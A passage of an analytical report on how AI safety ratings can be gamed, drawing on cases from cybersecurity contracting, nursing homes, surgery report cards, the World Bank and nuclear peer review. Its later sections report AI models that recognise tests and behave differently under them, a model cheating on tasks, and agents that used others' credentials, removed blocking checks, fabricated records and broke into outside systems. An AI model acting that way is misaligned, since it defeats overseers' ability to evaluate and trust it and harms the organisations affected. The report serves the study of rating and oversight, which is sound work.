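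The first error may have been partly due to ignorance. Until the month it submitted the score, MORSECORP had no consolidated written plan describing how each of its systems met the requirements. But ignorance can't explain why it left the score uncorrected for 11 months after the consultant's warning. Crowell & Moring's *For Better or MORSE* (2025), a law firm's note to clients, calls this the first settlement over a contractor's failure to update its own score after an outside assessment produced a lower one.

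According to Bass, Berry & Sims' *Key Takeaways from DOJ's Continued Cybersecurity Enforcement*, the whistleblower was MORSECORP's head of security, who sued in January 2023 under the False Claims Act. This law lets private citizens sue on the government's behalf over false claims for public money and keep part of what the government recovers. The whistleblower's share was $851,000. One settlement can't show how many other contractors inflate their scores, but MORSECORP's score of 104 had been in the database for two years before anyone sued.

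The Defense Department has been moving towards outside certification through its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification programme. *Government Contractor Settles FCA Case Over Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Violations* (Ridgway, Simon and colleagues, 2025) lists the programme among the requirements on which MORSECORP's payments partly depended. Many contractors now need an accredited outside firm to assess them against the same 110 requirements, while others may still assess themselves. The contractor hires the assessor, so the conflict of interest that Duflo and colleagues studied in Gujarat remains.

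AI developers also have security chiefs and outside testers who could know that a published claim is false. But the developers don't score themselves on a common list with fixed point values, so a false answer is harder to prove. MORSECORP's score of 104 was plainly wrong, whereas a company that calls its safety framework "substantially implemented" could defend that description even if much of the work were unfinished. The False Claims Act could apply to an AI developer that misdescribed its security to win a federal contract, but not to one that only gave the Future of Life Institute a false survey answer.

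### Falls that nursing homes didn't report

Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people, rates nursing homes from one to five stars. According to Brookings (2016), the rating combined on-site inspections by independent inspectors with staffing and quality-of-care data that the homes reported themselves. Medicare has since switched to payroll records for staffing. Brookings cites a study in which one-star homes lost 8% of their market share after the ratings came out and five-star homes gained more than 6%.

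One of the quality measures is the percentage of long-stay residents who have had a fall with a major injury. *Underreporting of Quality Measures and Associated Facility Characteristics and Racial Disparities* quotes the instructions to nursing homes, which define a major injury as a broken bone, a dislocated joint or certain serious head injuries. People with such injuries usually go to hospital, and the hospital bills Medicare, so the fall should appear in both the home's record and the hospital's bill. The home looks better if it leaves the fall out, but the hospital has to include it to get paid.

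In a 2020 study, Prachi Sanghavi, Shengyuan Pan and Daryl Caudry matched Medicare claims for fall injuries with nursing homes' own reports and found that the homes had left out a large share of the falls. Some omissions may have been innocent, since the person who fills in the form may never learn the hospital's diagnosis. But omissions improve a home's rating whatever the reason. If two homes each have 100 long-stay residents, and six in each home have a bad fall, the home that reports all six looks twice as dangerous as the one that reports three.

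In *Winning at All Costs* (2018), Han, Yaraghi and Gopal looked for implausibly high ratings because they had no second record of each event to check against. They combined the star ratings of 1,219 Californian nursing homes from 2009 to 2013 with the homes' financial data and complaints about them. According to NIHCM Foundation's *Do Nursing Homes Inflate Their Medicare Star Ratings* (2017), they then used the homes that showed no sign of inflation to model what rating a home should get. They predicted the highest plausible rating for every other home and flagged any home whose actual rating was higher.

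Researchers concluded that between 6% and 8.5% of nursing homes had inflated their figures, according to HealthExec's *How nursing homes may be gaming Medicare star ratings*. Larger homes and for-profit homes were more likely to have done so, according to UConn Today's *Some Nursing Homes are Inflating Their Medicare Ratings*.

These percentages are rough, because the method would wrongly flag a home that really was better than the model predicted and would miss one that inflated its rating from two stars to a believable four. Homes' self-reports also showed little correlation with inspectors' findings. That is suspicious, but the two partly cover different things, so they wouldn't have matched perfectly even if every home had been honest.

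Han and colleagues' method wouldn't work on nine AI developers, because that is far too few to learn what an honest one looks like. Matching records is more promising. Courts, hospitals and the victims of cyberattacks all record harm for their own reasons, and a rater could check whether a developer's list of incidents includes the ones that became public. But these records often won't show which AI model was involved, if any, and the developer usually holds the conversation logs that would settle it. So a rater might catch a particular omission but be unable to estimate how many others there were.

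### Surgeons and the patients they accept

A rating can also mislead even when every figure in it is true. In December 1990, New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for coronary bypass surgery, and in 1992 it added rates for individual surgeons. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but a surgeon examining a patient can notice things that a database doesn't record. Surgeons can improve their published figures by operating better or by turning away people who look likely to die.

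Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, tested whether surgeons did this, using Medicare data from 1987 to 1994. They studied people who had just had a heart attack because hospitals couldn't choose these patients. A heart attack is an emergency, so patients almost always go into the first hospital they reach. Bypass surgery is usually planned, so surgeons have time to decide whom to accept.

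The researchers measured how ill patients were beforehand by the cost of their hospital care in the previous year. The table shows the average cost before and after the report cards, in constant dollars.

| Patients | Place | 1990 | 1994 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | New York and Pennsylvania | $3,110 | $3,373 | +8.5% |
| Heart attack | All other states | $2,660 | $2,910 | +9.4% |
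| Bypass surgery | New York and Pennsylvania | $4,850 | $4,511 | −7.0% |
| Bypass surgery | All other states | $3,657 | $3,660 | +0.1% |

The health of heart attack patients changed in much the same way everywhere, but in the two states with report cards, the group of patients who received bypasses became healthier. Surgeons there also did more bypasses on heart attack patients, and all of the increase was among the healthier ones. This agrees with an earlier survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, in which 63% of heart surgeons reported accepting only healthier candidates because of the report cards.

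Earlier studies of New York had praised the report cards because deaths after bypass surgery fell sharply. Dranove and colleagues also find that the death rate within a year fell among people who had the operation, by about one percentage point, but they argue that this was because the patients were healthier. Among all heart attack patients, including those who never had surgery, they find no overall benefit. Healthier patients did slightly better, but the share of sicker patients who returned to hospital with heart failure within a year rose by about two percentage points, from a base of 9.4%.

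There is strong evidence that surgeons selected patients, but less complete evidence that this harmed the sickest ones. In the main analysis, sicker heart attack patients had about as many bypasses as before. Per hundred patients, they had 1.5 to 1.7 fewer angioplasties (a less invasive way to open blocked arteries) but about two more heart failure readmissions, so the drop in angioplasties alone is unlikely to explain the harm. Dranove and colleagues also blame delays and a general caution about invasive treatment, and acknowledge that medical practice probably changed in ways they couldn't observe. Something else that happened in those two states might account for part of the result, although it holds when they are compared only with three neighbouring states.

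They also warn against reading their results too negatively. Their data cover at most the first four years, and better surgeons might take longer to replace worse ones. Some of the sorting was useful, because teaching hospitals took on more of the severely ill. Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores* (2012), a blog post on later work, concludes that report cards change which patients get treated, and improve quality, only when the public can see them. A rating that is never published might therefore have neither effect.

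An AI developer scored on incidents could do what the surgeons did, for example by refusing to discuss health with people who seem seriously ill. Its record would improve while those people went without help or used a worse model. A rater would need a group of users or requests that the developer hadn't chosen, equivalent to the heart attack patients. Outsiders can send every company the same test questions, but they can't see whom a company turns away, because no AI equivalent of Medicare keeps records on all the company's potential users.

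### A ranking changed from the inside

The World Bank's *Doing Business* report ranked countries by how easy their rules made it to run a company. The Bank belongs to its member governments, so it was grading its own shareholders. After the Bank found irregularities in the 2018 and 2020 editions, it hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The resulting report, *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021), drew on 80,000 documents and more than three dozen interviews.

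China ranked 78th in the 2017 edition. Its score rose in the draft of the next edition, but its rank fell to 85th because the countries near it had improved more. Chinese officials had been complaining about the ranking for months, and the Bank was negotiating a capital increase with its members, including China.

The investigators describe several attempts to raise China's rank. Aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, asked what would happen if the team added data from Hong Kong. China would have risen to 70th, but Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, rejected this for political reasons. The team also considered counting only the better of Beijing and Shanghai, but that would have helped competing countries as well. The team's leaders finally looked for data points that someone could reasonably question, and changed three of them. For example, they gave China more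 credit for a law on secured loans, which experts disagreed about. The changes raised China's score by nearly a point and returned it to 78th place.

The change to the loan law could be defended on its own, but the team had looked for changes that would help China without affecting other countries' data. An outsider who checked only the published figures might have found nothing wrong. Scores in the middle of the ranking were also so close that less than one point separated countries seven places apart.

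Devex's *World Bank scraps Doing Business rankings due to data irregularities* reports that Georgieva disagreed "fundamentally" with the findings about her role. The investigators found no evidence that Kim had directly ordered improper changes, and they didn't accuse the Chinese officials of doing anything wrong.

In the 2020 edition, the team altered Saudi Arabia's data so that the country would overtake Jordan as the most improved. Saudi Arabia was paying the Bank for advice, some of it on the subjects *Doing Business* measured. Machen and colleagues suggest that first place would have made this advice look effective. Most of the staff they interviewed raised the conflict of interest between selling advice and publishing the ranking.

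The World Bank's *Data Integrity in Production Process of the Doing Business Report* records that members of the team reported the irregularities in June 2020, more than two and a half years after the edition with China's altered data came out. Many had feared a senior official, Simeon Djankov, and they waited until he had left the Bank. The World Bank (2021) then ended *Doing Business*.

Raters of AI developers have smaller versions of the same problems. SaferAI scored a framework it had helped write. Stanford let companies respond to its provisional scores, and they could use that chance to lobby for better ones. But no AI company owns its raters the way governments own the World Bank.

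Improper changes might be harder to discover in AI ratings, because a small nonprofit has fewer employees who could report them. The Future of Life Institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders couldn't tell if one had changed under pressure. SaferAI's published reasons for each score would help, but outsiders would still need the drafts to notice that a defensible score had changed at a convenient time.

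### Polluters with bad grades

Bad grades can also lead to real improvement. The best-known evidence is Chatterji and Toffel's working paper *Shamed and Able*, published as a journal article in 2010, which examines how companies respond to environmental ratings. According to Chicago Booth Review's *One way to tame polluters* (2015), companies with poor ratings tended to cut their toxic emissions more than companies with good ratings or none. Boston College's *How firms respond to being rated* adds that companies in highly regulated industries were more likely to improve.

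Chatterji and Toffel judged companies by their emissions rather than their next rating, so a company couldn't count as improved just by publishing a better environmental policy. But American factories report their own toxic emissions to the government, often using estimates rather than measurements, so some of the reduction could have come from changes in how they estimated.

Another possible explanation is that companies with bad ratings had more pollution to cut, or had just had an unusually bad year. A comparison with unrated companies accounts for this only if those companies were polluting just as much at the start. The study is still good evidence that ratings can change what companies report about their conduct, and probably some of the conduct too.

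Ratings may even affect companies that aren't rated. *Can ratings have indirect effects?* finds that companies often reduced their emissions when more of their peers were rated, though the effect varied with the company's own rating and with competition and regulation. This is an argument for AI scorecards that cover many companies, not just the leaders.

There is less evidence that AI developers respond to bad grades in the same way. After poor grades in December 2025, Meta's score on the AI Safety Index rose but xAI's fell. Chatterji and Toffel could also compare hundreds of companies on a quantity that every factory had to report. AI developers don't report anything comparable, so anyone repeating the study would have to rely mostly on the scorecards themselves, and couldn't tell whether a company had improved its practices or only its paperwork. A company with a bad grade also needs to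 know what to fix, which is difficult if raters disagree as much as sustainability raters do.

### Nuclear operators that review each other in private

American nuclear operators get ratings too, but the public never sees them. The operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Every company licensed to run or build a commercial nuclear plant in the US is a member. INPO describes how it works in its chapter of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The United States of America Tenth National Report*, published in 2026.

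INPO's review teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, visit each nuclear plant, examine its operations and safety culture, and brief the company's chief executive. The plant receives a written report and a numerical rating. INPO's Jeff Place explains in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026) that if the reviewers find a serious enough gap, they formally document it and its causes and work with the plant to close it. INPO then checks that the plant has made the corrections.

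INPO members have to keep the reports confidential. INPO argues that plant staff speak frankly only because they trust that nobody will use their answers against them in public. A plant manager who admits to a weakness gets help from someone who has solved the same problem elsewhere. In the AI Safety Index survey, admitting to a weakness lowers a company's public grade.

INPO relies on pressure other than publicity. Chief executives must attend a meeting to discuss the plant evaluations, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). If a company doesn't fix a serious problem, INPO can go to its chief executive, then to its board, and finally suspend its membership. The industry's collective insurer also receives the evaluation reports, and the results affect members' premiums.

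The reviews seem to be demanding. In *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, Camacho (2026) quotes the chair of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the government regulator, who considers INPO's process far more intrusive than his own agency's. INPO points to record performance, including plants that run at a median of more than 93% of their capability, and Camacho cites a 1998 MIT modelling study that credited INPO with fewer unexpected shutdowns. But it is hard to prove that the reviews made plants safer, because every operator joined, leaving no similar American plants for comparison, and regulation also changed after Three Mile Island.

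Secrecy also makes it hard for anyone outside the industry to check whether INPO's ratings are fair or too lenient. The main safeguard is that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission runs its own inspections, can observe some of INPO's with the plant's agreement, and can use operating data that INPO collects. If INPO learns that a plant has broken federal rules and hasn't reported it, INPO makes sure the regulator finds out. Congress's audit office, the GAO (1991), reviewed the relationship between INPO and the regulator at the request of two members of Congress, who had noted that INPO's evaluations could be a useful source of information for the regulator.

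The system also requires a lot of people. INPO has around 375 staff, including employees on loan from its members, and it expected to borrow another 650 for short assignments in 2025. Its budget is about $110 million.

AI developers could copy the site visits and the confidentiality more easily than the conditions that make nuclear operators accept them. Nuclear companies believe that one bad accident could ruin all of them, and most don't compete for customers with the plants whose staff review them. AI developers compete directly, and a reviewer from another company might leave with valuable secrets. They would also need an insurer with access to the reports, or some other way to make a company lose money for a bad private rating.

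Nuclear start-ups may be a better comparison. Camacho reports that only one of the nine companies in a government pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's supplier programme. One of the others thought it was too early to commit without knowing how the regulator would oversee small reactors, but several were open to joining later.

If AI developers set up such a system, reviewers on site could find weaknesses that no public scorecard can detect, such as an emergency drill that never took place. But without a regulator with its own inspectors, outsiders would have to take the industry's word that the reviewers had been thorough and that the companies had fixed the weaknesses found.

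## What AI developers have left out, changed or reported late

Outsiders find most of AI developers' lapses by comparing documents, because they have no equivalent of the hospital bills that revealed unreported falls in nursing homes. Anyone can check whether a developer released a system card with a model, or whether a new version of a safety framework drops a promise from the previous one. Selective test results and unreported incidents are much harder to detect.

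### Missing and late system cards

In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4, its most advanced model at the time, without a system card. At the Seoul summit a year earlier, xAI had promised to disclose its models' capabilities and inappropriate uses, and to be open about its risk assessments. xAI didn't respond when Fortune asked whether a card existed or would be published (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*).

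Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no details of the results. xAI's practice may have been better than its documents suggested. But Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at its competitor Anthropic, pointed out that outsiders couldn't tell whether xAI had run the tests properly or whether the results showed a need for more safeguards.

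xAI published its first model card that August, together with its final safety framework, according to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the AI Lab Watch blog. It has published others since. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), from April, covers malicious use and loss of control, as well as the model's ability to help with weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. Forkast reported that the company then released Grok 4.5 in July 2026 with no card and no safety results. That is a single trade-press report, and a card could have followed.

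Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card, although it had promised safety reports to the White House in 2023 and made similar promises under the G7's code of conduct and in Seoul. On 2 April it told Fortune that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). Google published a six-page card on 16 April, about three weeks after releasing the model.

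Google told Fortune that any suggestion it had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate". Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) said that the company publishes one detailed technical report per model family, and that the next would follow once the 2.5 series was generally available. The longer report appeared in late June.

This defence depends on what counts as a release. Google called the March version a "Preview" in its first card, then changed the label to "Experimental" in an updated card, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*. The public could use the model from March, whatever its label. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter asking Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can access it, according to Nolan's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (2025). That definition is more sensible for a safety report, because people can misuse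 a model as soon as they have access to it.

Google also told Fortune that the UK AI Security Institute had tested Gemini 2.5, after leaving that question unanswered in April. The company apparently had a good practice but disclosed it late. A rater assessing the model would have found no model card in early April, a six-page card in May and a full report in July.

OpenAI published the system card for Deep Research weeks after releasing the tool. It said it would not publish a safety report for GPT-4.1 because the model was "not a frontier model" and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini did better on many benchmarks. This is a stronger defence than Google's. The White House commitment covered only major releases more powerful than the existing state of the art, so OpenAI may have kept its word. But letting a company choose which models are important enough for a report also gives it control over which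 ones outsiders can examine.

The existence of a model card is a weak indicator of safety practices. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded open models on the website Hugging Face. All but two had a model card, but only 376 had any fields specifically about safety. Many of those contained general warnings, such as that a model "may generate harmful content", without describing a test. More popular models didn't have more thorough documentation, so user demand doesn't seem to push developers to write better cards.

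### Promises that companies weakened

In its draft framework of February 2025, xAI (2025) listed benchmarks that it might use to limit the risk of misuse. One was a set of questions about practical laboratory work with viruses. The draft gave 15% as an example of a maximum score. Expert virologists averaged 22.1%, and the best AI models had already reached 35.4%. A model that capable could have stayed within this limit only if its safeguards blocked many of its answers.

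xAI presented these figures as examples and said it would set the real thresholds in a later version. But according to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, the final framework doesn't contain them. In that version, xAI (2025) described thresholds that it "may utilize", and explained that it planned to keep adjusting the framework as its models and their uses changed. xAI also dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. The draft had promised to notify law enforcement immediately in an emergency, while the final version says only that xAI may do so.

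The final framework does contain numerical limits. For example, xAI would accept a model that gave dishonest answers less than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. The AI Lab Watch post argues that this test has almost nothing to do with the danger of losing control of an AI system. A week after publishing the framework, xAI announced the release of Grok Code Fast 1, which had a dishonesty rate of 71.9%, according to the version of *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* posted on the forum LessWrong.

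xAI didn't directly acknowledge exceeding its own limit. It explained that the model was less capable than Grok 4 in dangerous fields and that it didn't expect people to use it widely as a general assistant, so the result didn't currently raise serious concerns. Those may be good reasons to accept a higher rate for a coding model, but xAI gave them only when it had a model that failed the test. A scorecard that rewards numerical thresholds would have given xAI credit for this one, although the company released a model that exceeded it within days.

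xAI has since replaced that framework. In a version dated 30 June 2026, xAI (2026) draws on the EU's code of practice and says that it continuously checks whether new kinds of risk are serious enough to include. The Future of Life Institute had stopped collecting evidence for its July index four weeks earlier, so xAI's D for Safety Frameworks doesn't reflect this text.

Google DeepMind made its thresholds less precise when it moved from the second to the third version of its framework. The second version defined one danger level as AI that speeds up AI research substantially, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate, while the third refers only to "historical rates". Stelling and colleagues also found that the company had replaced the names of three internal safety councils with the phrase "appropriate governance function" and added a provision that lets it justify releasing a model on the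 grounds that it adds little risk beyond that of models competitors have already released. They found no clear justification for these changes, or for xAI's.

OpenAI also removed a dedicated effort to find new categories of risk, which it had set up in an early version of its framework. OpenAI acknowledged in that version that its list of categories was almost certainly incomplete. None of the twelve companies that SaferAI rated now scores above 10% for committing to look for unknown risks.

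The most important changes concern commitments to pause. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticised retreats at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and the institute found that Meta had also weakened its promise to stop unilaterally if a model came close to a danger threshold. Meta's threshold applies only if its model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophic scenario, so it might not apply if a competitor's model were equally dangerous. Of the changes that SaferAI examined, only Anthropic's came with a long public explanation.

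Revising early rules can be reasonable. The companies wrote them before building the models they cover, and some of the original commitments may have been badly calibrated. For example, a company can't apply a threshold of twice the earlier pace of AI research without an agreed way to measure that pace. A company might also shorten its public text while improving its internal procedures.

The rest of the case is about competition. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's association, notes that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its competitors use weaker safeguards. Anthropic made a similar argument in its earlier framework, writing that relaxing its own safeguards would add little risk if competitors lacked equivalent ones. On this view, a company that pauses alone loses its lead to a less careful one, and the public may be no safer.

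That argument becomes much weaker once every company adopts it. If four developers each promise to pause only when the other three do, all four can keep their promises without ever pausing. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. But the institute points out that their proposals depend on several companies, including some in China, stopping at the same time on terms everyone can verify. None of them offered to go first or defined what would start or end a pause.

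Raters have good reason to mark down a weakened promise, but doing so can discourage companies from making promises at all. Mistral, for example, can't lose marks for withdrawing a pause commitment, because it never published a framework. Outsiders can more easily tell whether a change reflects learning or backsliding when a company publishes its reasons and a list of changes. A scorecard could reward this disclosure separately while still lowering the score for the lost commitment.

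### A complaint under California's law

A company can also weaken a promise by interpreting it narrowly. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Since January, California's SB-53 has allowed fines for such a breach.

OpenAI had classified GPT-5.3-Codex as High risk for cybersecurity. The Midas Project said that the framework then required safeguards against the model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI hadn't put them in place before release. OpenAI replied that these safeguards are necessary only when High cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said that the model had shown no such autonomy in its tests, and that its internal experts had confirmed this.

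*OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports two weaknesses in this defence. OpenAI conceded that the wording of its framework was "ambiguous", and clarified it only in the safety report it published with the model. It also admitted it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relies on substitute tests. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI couldn't rule out long-range autonomy, since an earlier and less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for working autonomously.

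Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, thought the original text "doesn't look ambiguous". Calvin isn't neutral, because Encode campaigns for AI regulation and its founder sat on the panel for the July AI Safety Index. OpenAI isn't neutral either, and a court or regulator would have to decide what the framework required. When Fortune asked in February, California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

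The dispute shows a weakness in scoring frameworks by their text. A rater who read OpenAI's framework as the Midas Project did would have given it credit for a safeguard that OpenAI didn't think it had promised. Outsiders can find revisions by comparing two versions of a framework, but if a company reinterprets a sentence without changing it, they may not learn how the company reads it until a model comes out.

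### Publishing only the best result

The best-known accusation of selective publication concerns Chatbot Arena, a capability ranking run by LMArena. The site shows people two anonymous answers to the same question and ranks models by how often people prefer their answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that the site let some developers test many private versions of a model and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models also appear on the site.

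LMArena replied that the study contained errors and that its policy on pre-release testing had been public since March 2024. It invited every developer to submit more models, and argued that a company isn't treated unfairly just because a competitor chooses to run more tests. It also saw no point in publishing scores for versions that nobody else could use.

The offer may well have been open to everyone, but picking the best result still inflates the score. Suppose a developer has 27 equally safe versions of a model and measures how often each one refuses harmful requests. If the random error in each measurement has a standard deviation of two percentage points, the version with the highest score will, on average, look about four points better than it is. The developer hasn't lied and may not realise that the difference is due to chance. Testing the winner again on new requests would remove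 this inflation.

A developer that tries 27 genuinely different versions and releases the safest one does something useful. The score misleads readers only to the extent that the differences between the versions are random, or if the developer releases a different version from the one whose score it published.

It is unclear how far the Arena case applies to safety scores. Companies have less commercial reason to chase a high refusal rate than a high place in a popularity ranking, and the AI Safety Index includes safety benchmarks from Stanford and the Center for AI Safety that outsiders can run on a released model. Tests for dangerous capabilities are more vulnerable because the developer usually runs them itself and can choose among versions, prompts and settings before it writes the system card. LMArena knew how many versions each company had submitted, but outsiders have no such count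 for a company's internal tests, so they can't estimate how much luck affected the published result.

### Models that recognise tests

A safety score can also mislead even when the company has published everything, because a model may behave differently in a test than in ordinary use. Researchers call a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested "evaluation awareness". OpenAI acknowledges that it has already affected the results of behavioural tests. In December 2026, the company said that the ability grows with each generation of models, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). Newer models more easily spot made-up data or obstacles that seem designed to provoke a particular reaction, so a test that is realistic enough for one generation may not be for the next.

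Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, measured the effect at OpenAI. They studied how agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools, behave when they come across a warning. They compared six models' behaviour in a safety test with their behaviour in similar situations from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

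All six models did 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points worse in the test than in real use. People usually fear the opposite, that a model behaves well only while someone is checking. References to being in a test appeared in the models' written reasoning in 57% to 84% of test runs and 5% to 24% of real cases.

The model's success seems to have depended most on what it inferred the test was about. It succeeded 61.3% of the time when its reasoning correctly identified the aim as respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when it inferred that the aim was to resist malicious instructions planted by an attacker. This makes sense, because an unexpected warning in a file could be an attacker's trick, and suspecting a trick is a reason to ignore the warning.

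Those figures alone could mean that some tasks were both harder and easier to misread. But Hsu and Arnesen also ran an experiment that varied what they told the models. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference. Naming the right aim raised its success rate considerably, and naming the wrong one lowered it, so the model's idea of the aim affects the result. The comparison with real use is less certain, because they could only roughly match test cases with real ones. OpenAI also benefits from a finding that its models behave better in use than in tests, and outsiders can't check that finding without the Codex records.

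*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small test that found a worrying change between two versions of an Anthropic model. Given a task with a tempting way to cheat, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it.

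Fable 5.2 also had a cheating rate of about 10% across the tester's whole benchmark, roughly a third of the next best model's rate. But it exploited a scoring flaw on a task from another benchmark, which hadn't been designed to tempt it, so its low average may overstate how honestly it works elsewhere. The research took only a couple of days, and peralice describes it as very tentative.

Other developers' models show signs of the same ability. The Chinese model Kimi K2.6 scored 60% on evaluation awareness in research from a Singapore laboratory, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi's commentary on OpenAI's system card, quotes the company as finding more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

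Raters can't correct for the gap between test results and real use by subtracting a fixed amount from every score, because the gap varies in direction and size. OpenAI's models looked less safe in the test than in use, while Fable 5.2 probably looked safer. Two of OpenAI's models with the same test score could differ by as much as 27 points in real use, which is enough to change their order in a ranking. If a model's score rises from one edition of a scorecard to the next, the new version may be better at detecting the test rather than safer.

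The OpenAI and Fable studies used agents on longer tasks, so the effect on the AI Safety Index's benchmark indicators could be much larger or smaller. A rater could not tell whether a benchmark result holds in ordinary use without records that only the company has.

### Incidents that came to light after the grades

In 2026, several developers' AI systems got into other organisations' computer systems without permission. The important dates for a rater are when each incident happened, when the company found out and when it told anyone. A dash in the table means the date isn't established.

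| Incident | When it happened | When the company knew | When others learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: intrusions into outside organisations | From April | – | Anthropic disclosed them on 30 July |
| Google: intrusion | May | – | Google confirmed it in September |
| OpenAI: access to an Australian government portal | 18 June | August | OpenAI told the government on 10 September |
| OpenAI: attack on Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July |

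The AI Safety Index used evidence up to 3 June and was published on 7 July. Anthropic's first intrusions and Google's had happened by the cut-off, but neither company had disclosed them when the index was published. The panel therefore graded both companies on how they handle and report serious incidents without knowing about these. OpenAI's access to the Australian portal came between the cut-off and publication, and the attack on Hugging Face came after publication, so the index could not have included either, however promptly they were reported.

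The Australian case is the only one of the four with separate dates for the event, the discovery and the report to the affected government. OpenAI told the government 84 days after the access. It found out in August, 44 to 74 days after the access, and took another 10 to 40 days to report it. Most of the delay therefore came before OpenAI knew, which points to weak monitoring. The reporting delay could have been due to an investigation, legal advice or simple slowness, but the dates don't show which.

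Whether Anthropic reported the intrusions late depends on when it discovered them, and that date is missing. At least three months passed between the first intrusions and the disclosure. If Anthropic discovered them in late July, it was slow to notice but reported them quickly. If it knew in April, it noticed quickly but reported them late, and it withheld relevant facts while reviewers were grading it. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) attributes the intrusions to misconfigured tests, which doesn't show when the company noticed them. Google's discovery date is also missing, and three to five months passed between the intrusion and the confirmation.

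The public learned of the attack on Hugging Face fastest, because Hugging Face itself disclosed it three days after the attack ended. OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). In a letter from several states on 4 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) criticised OpenAI for failing to confirm that its supposedly isolated testing environment really was isolated. The letter cites a Reuters report from 24 July in which sources said that OpenAI didn't notice the attack for a week.

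Even a victim's prompt disclosure may not help raters much at first. Hugging Face disclosed the attack before anyone had publicly connected it to OpenAI, so a rater looking for OpenAI's incidents on 17 July would have found an attack with no developer named.

When a problem causes no harm outside the company, the public learns of it only if the developer reports it. In December, OpenAI disclosed that its audits had found models using other people's credentials to finish tasks, removing checks that blocked their progress and fabricating records without telling the user, according to Infobae. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing these findings, and says it plans to share more. But Infobae's account gives no dates or totals, so a rater can't tell from it whether OpenAI found the problems early, how common they were or how long it waited to report them.

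## Audits, penalties and scoring rules that make false ratings harder

Whether a false safety claim pays depends on how likely someone is to expose it and what the company would then lose. In the simplest model, lying pays when:

gain > audit chance × detection chance × penalty

Suppose a false claim about testing is worth $0.5 million to a developer because it helps win a contract. Auditors check one claim in ten and recognise half of the false ones they check. The chance of exposure is then 5%, so the penalty has to exceed $10 million before the company does better by telling the truth.

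California's SB-53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, so the expected fine in this example is $50,000, a tenth of what the company gains. A $1 million fine would be enough only if the chance of exposure were 50%, which would require auditing every claim. According to a California Legislature analysis, an earlier version of the bill had a $10 million maximum, which would have been just enough here.

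Other lawmakers have tied the penalty to the size of the company or model. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have allowed fines of up to 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine makers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the EU's AI Act.

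Large penalties may be necessary because a leading developer could probably gain more than $0.5 million. If a product would earn $1 million a day and a bad test result would delay it by three weeks, hiding the result is worth $21 million. At the same odds, the penalty would have to be $420 million.

### What the formula leaves out

Employees can also expose false claims. If there is an independent 20% chance that an employee reports a false claim, the total chance of exposure rises from 5% to 24%, and the necessary penalty falls from $10 million to about $2.1 million. Quadrupling the number of audits would have a slightly smaller effect.

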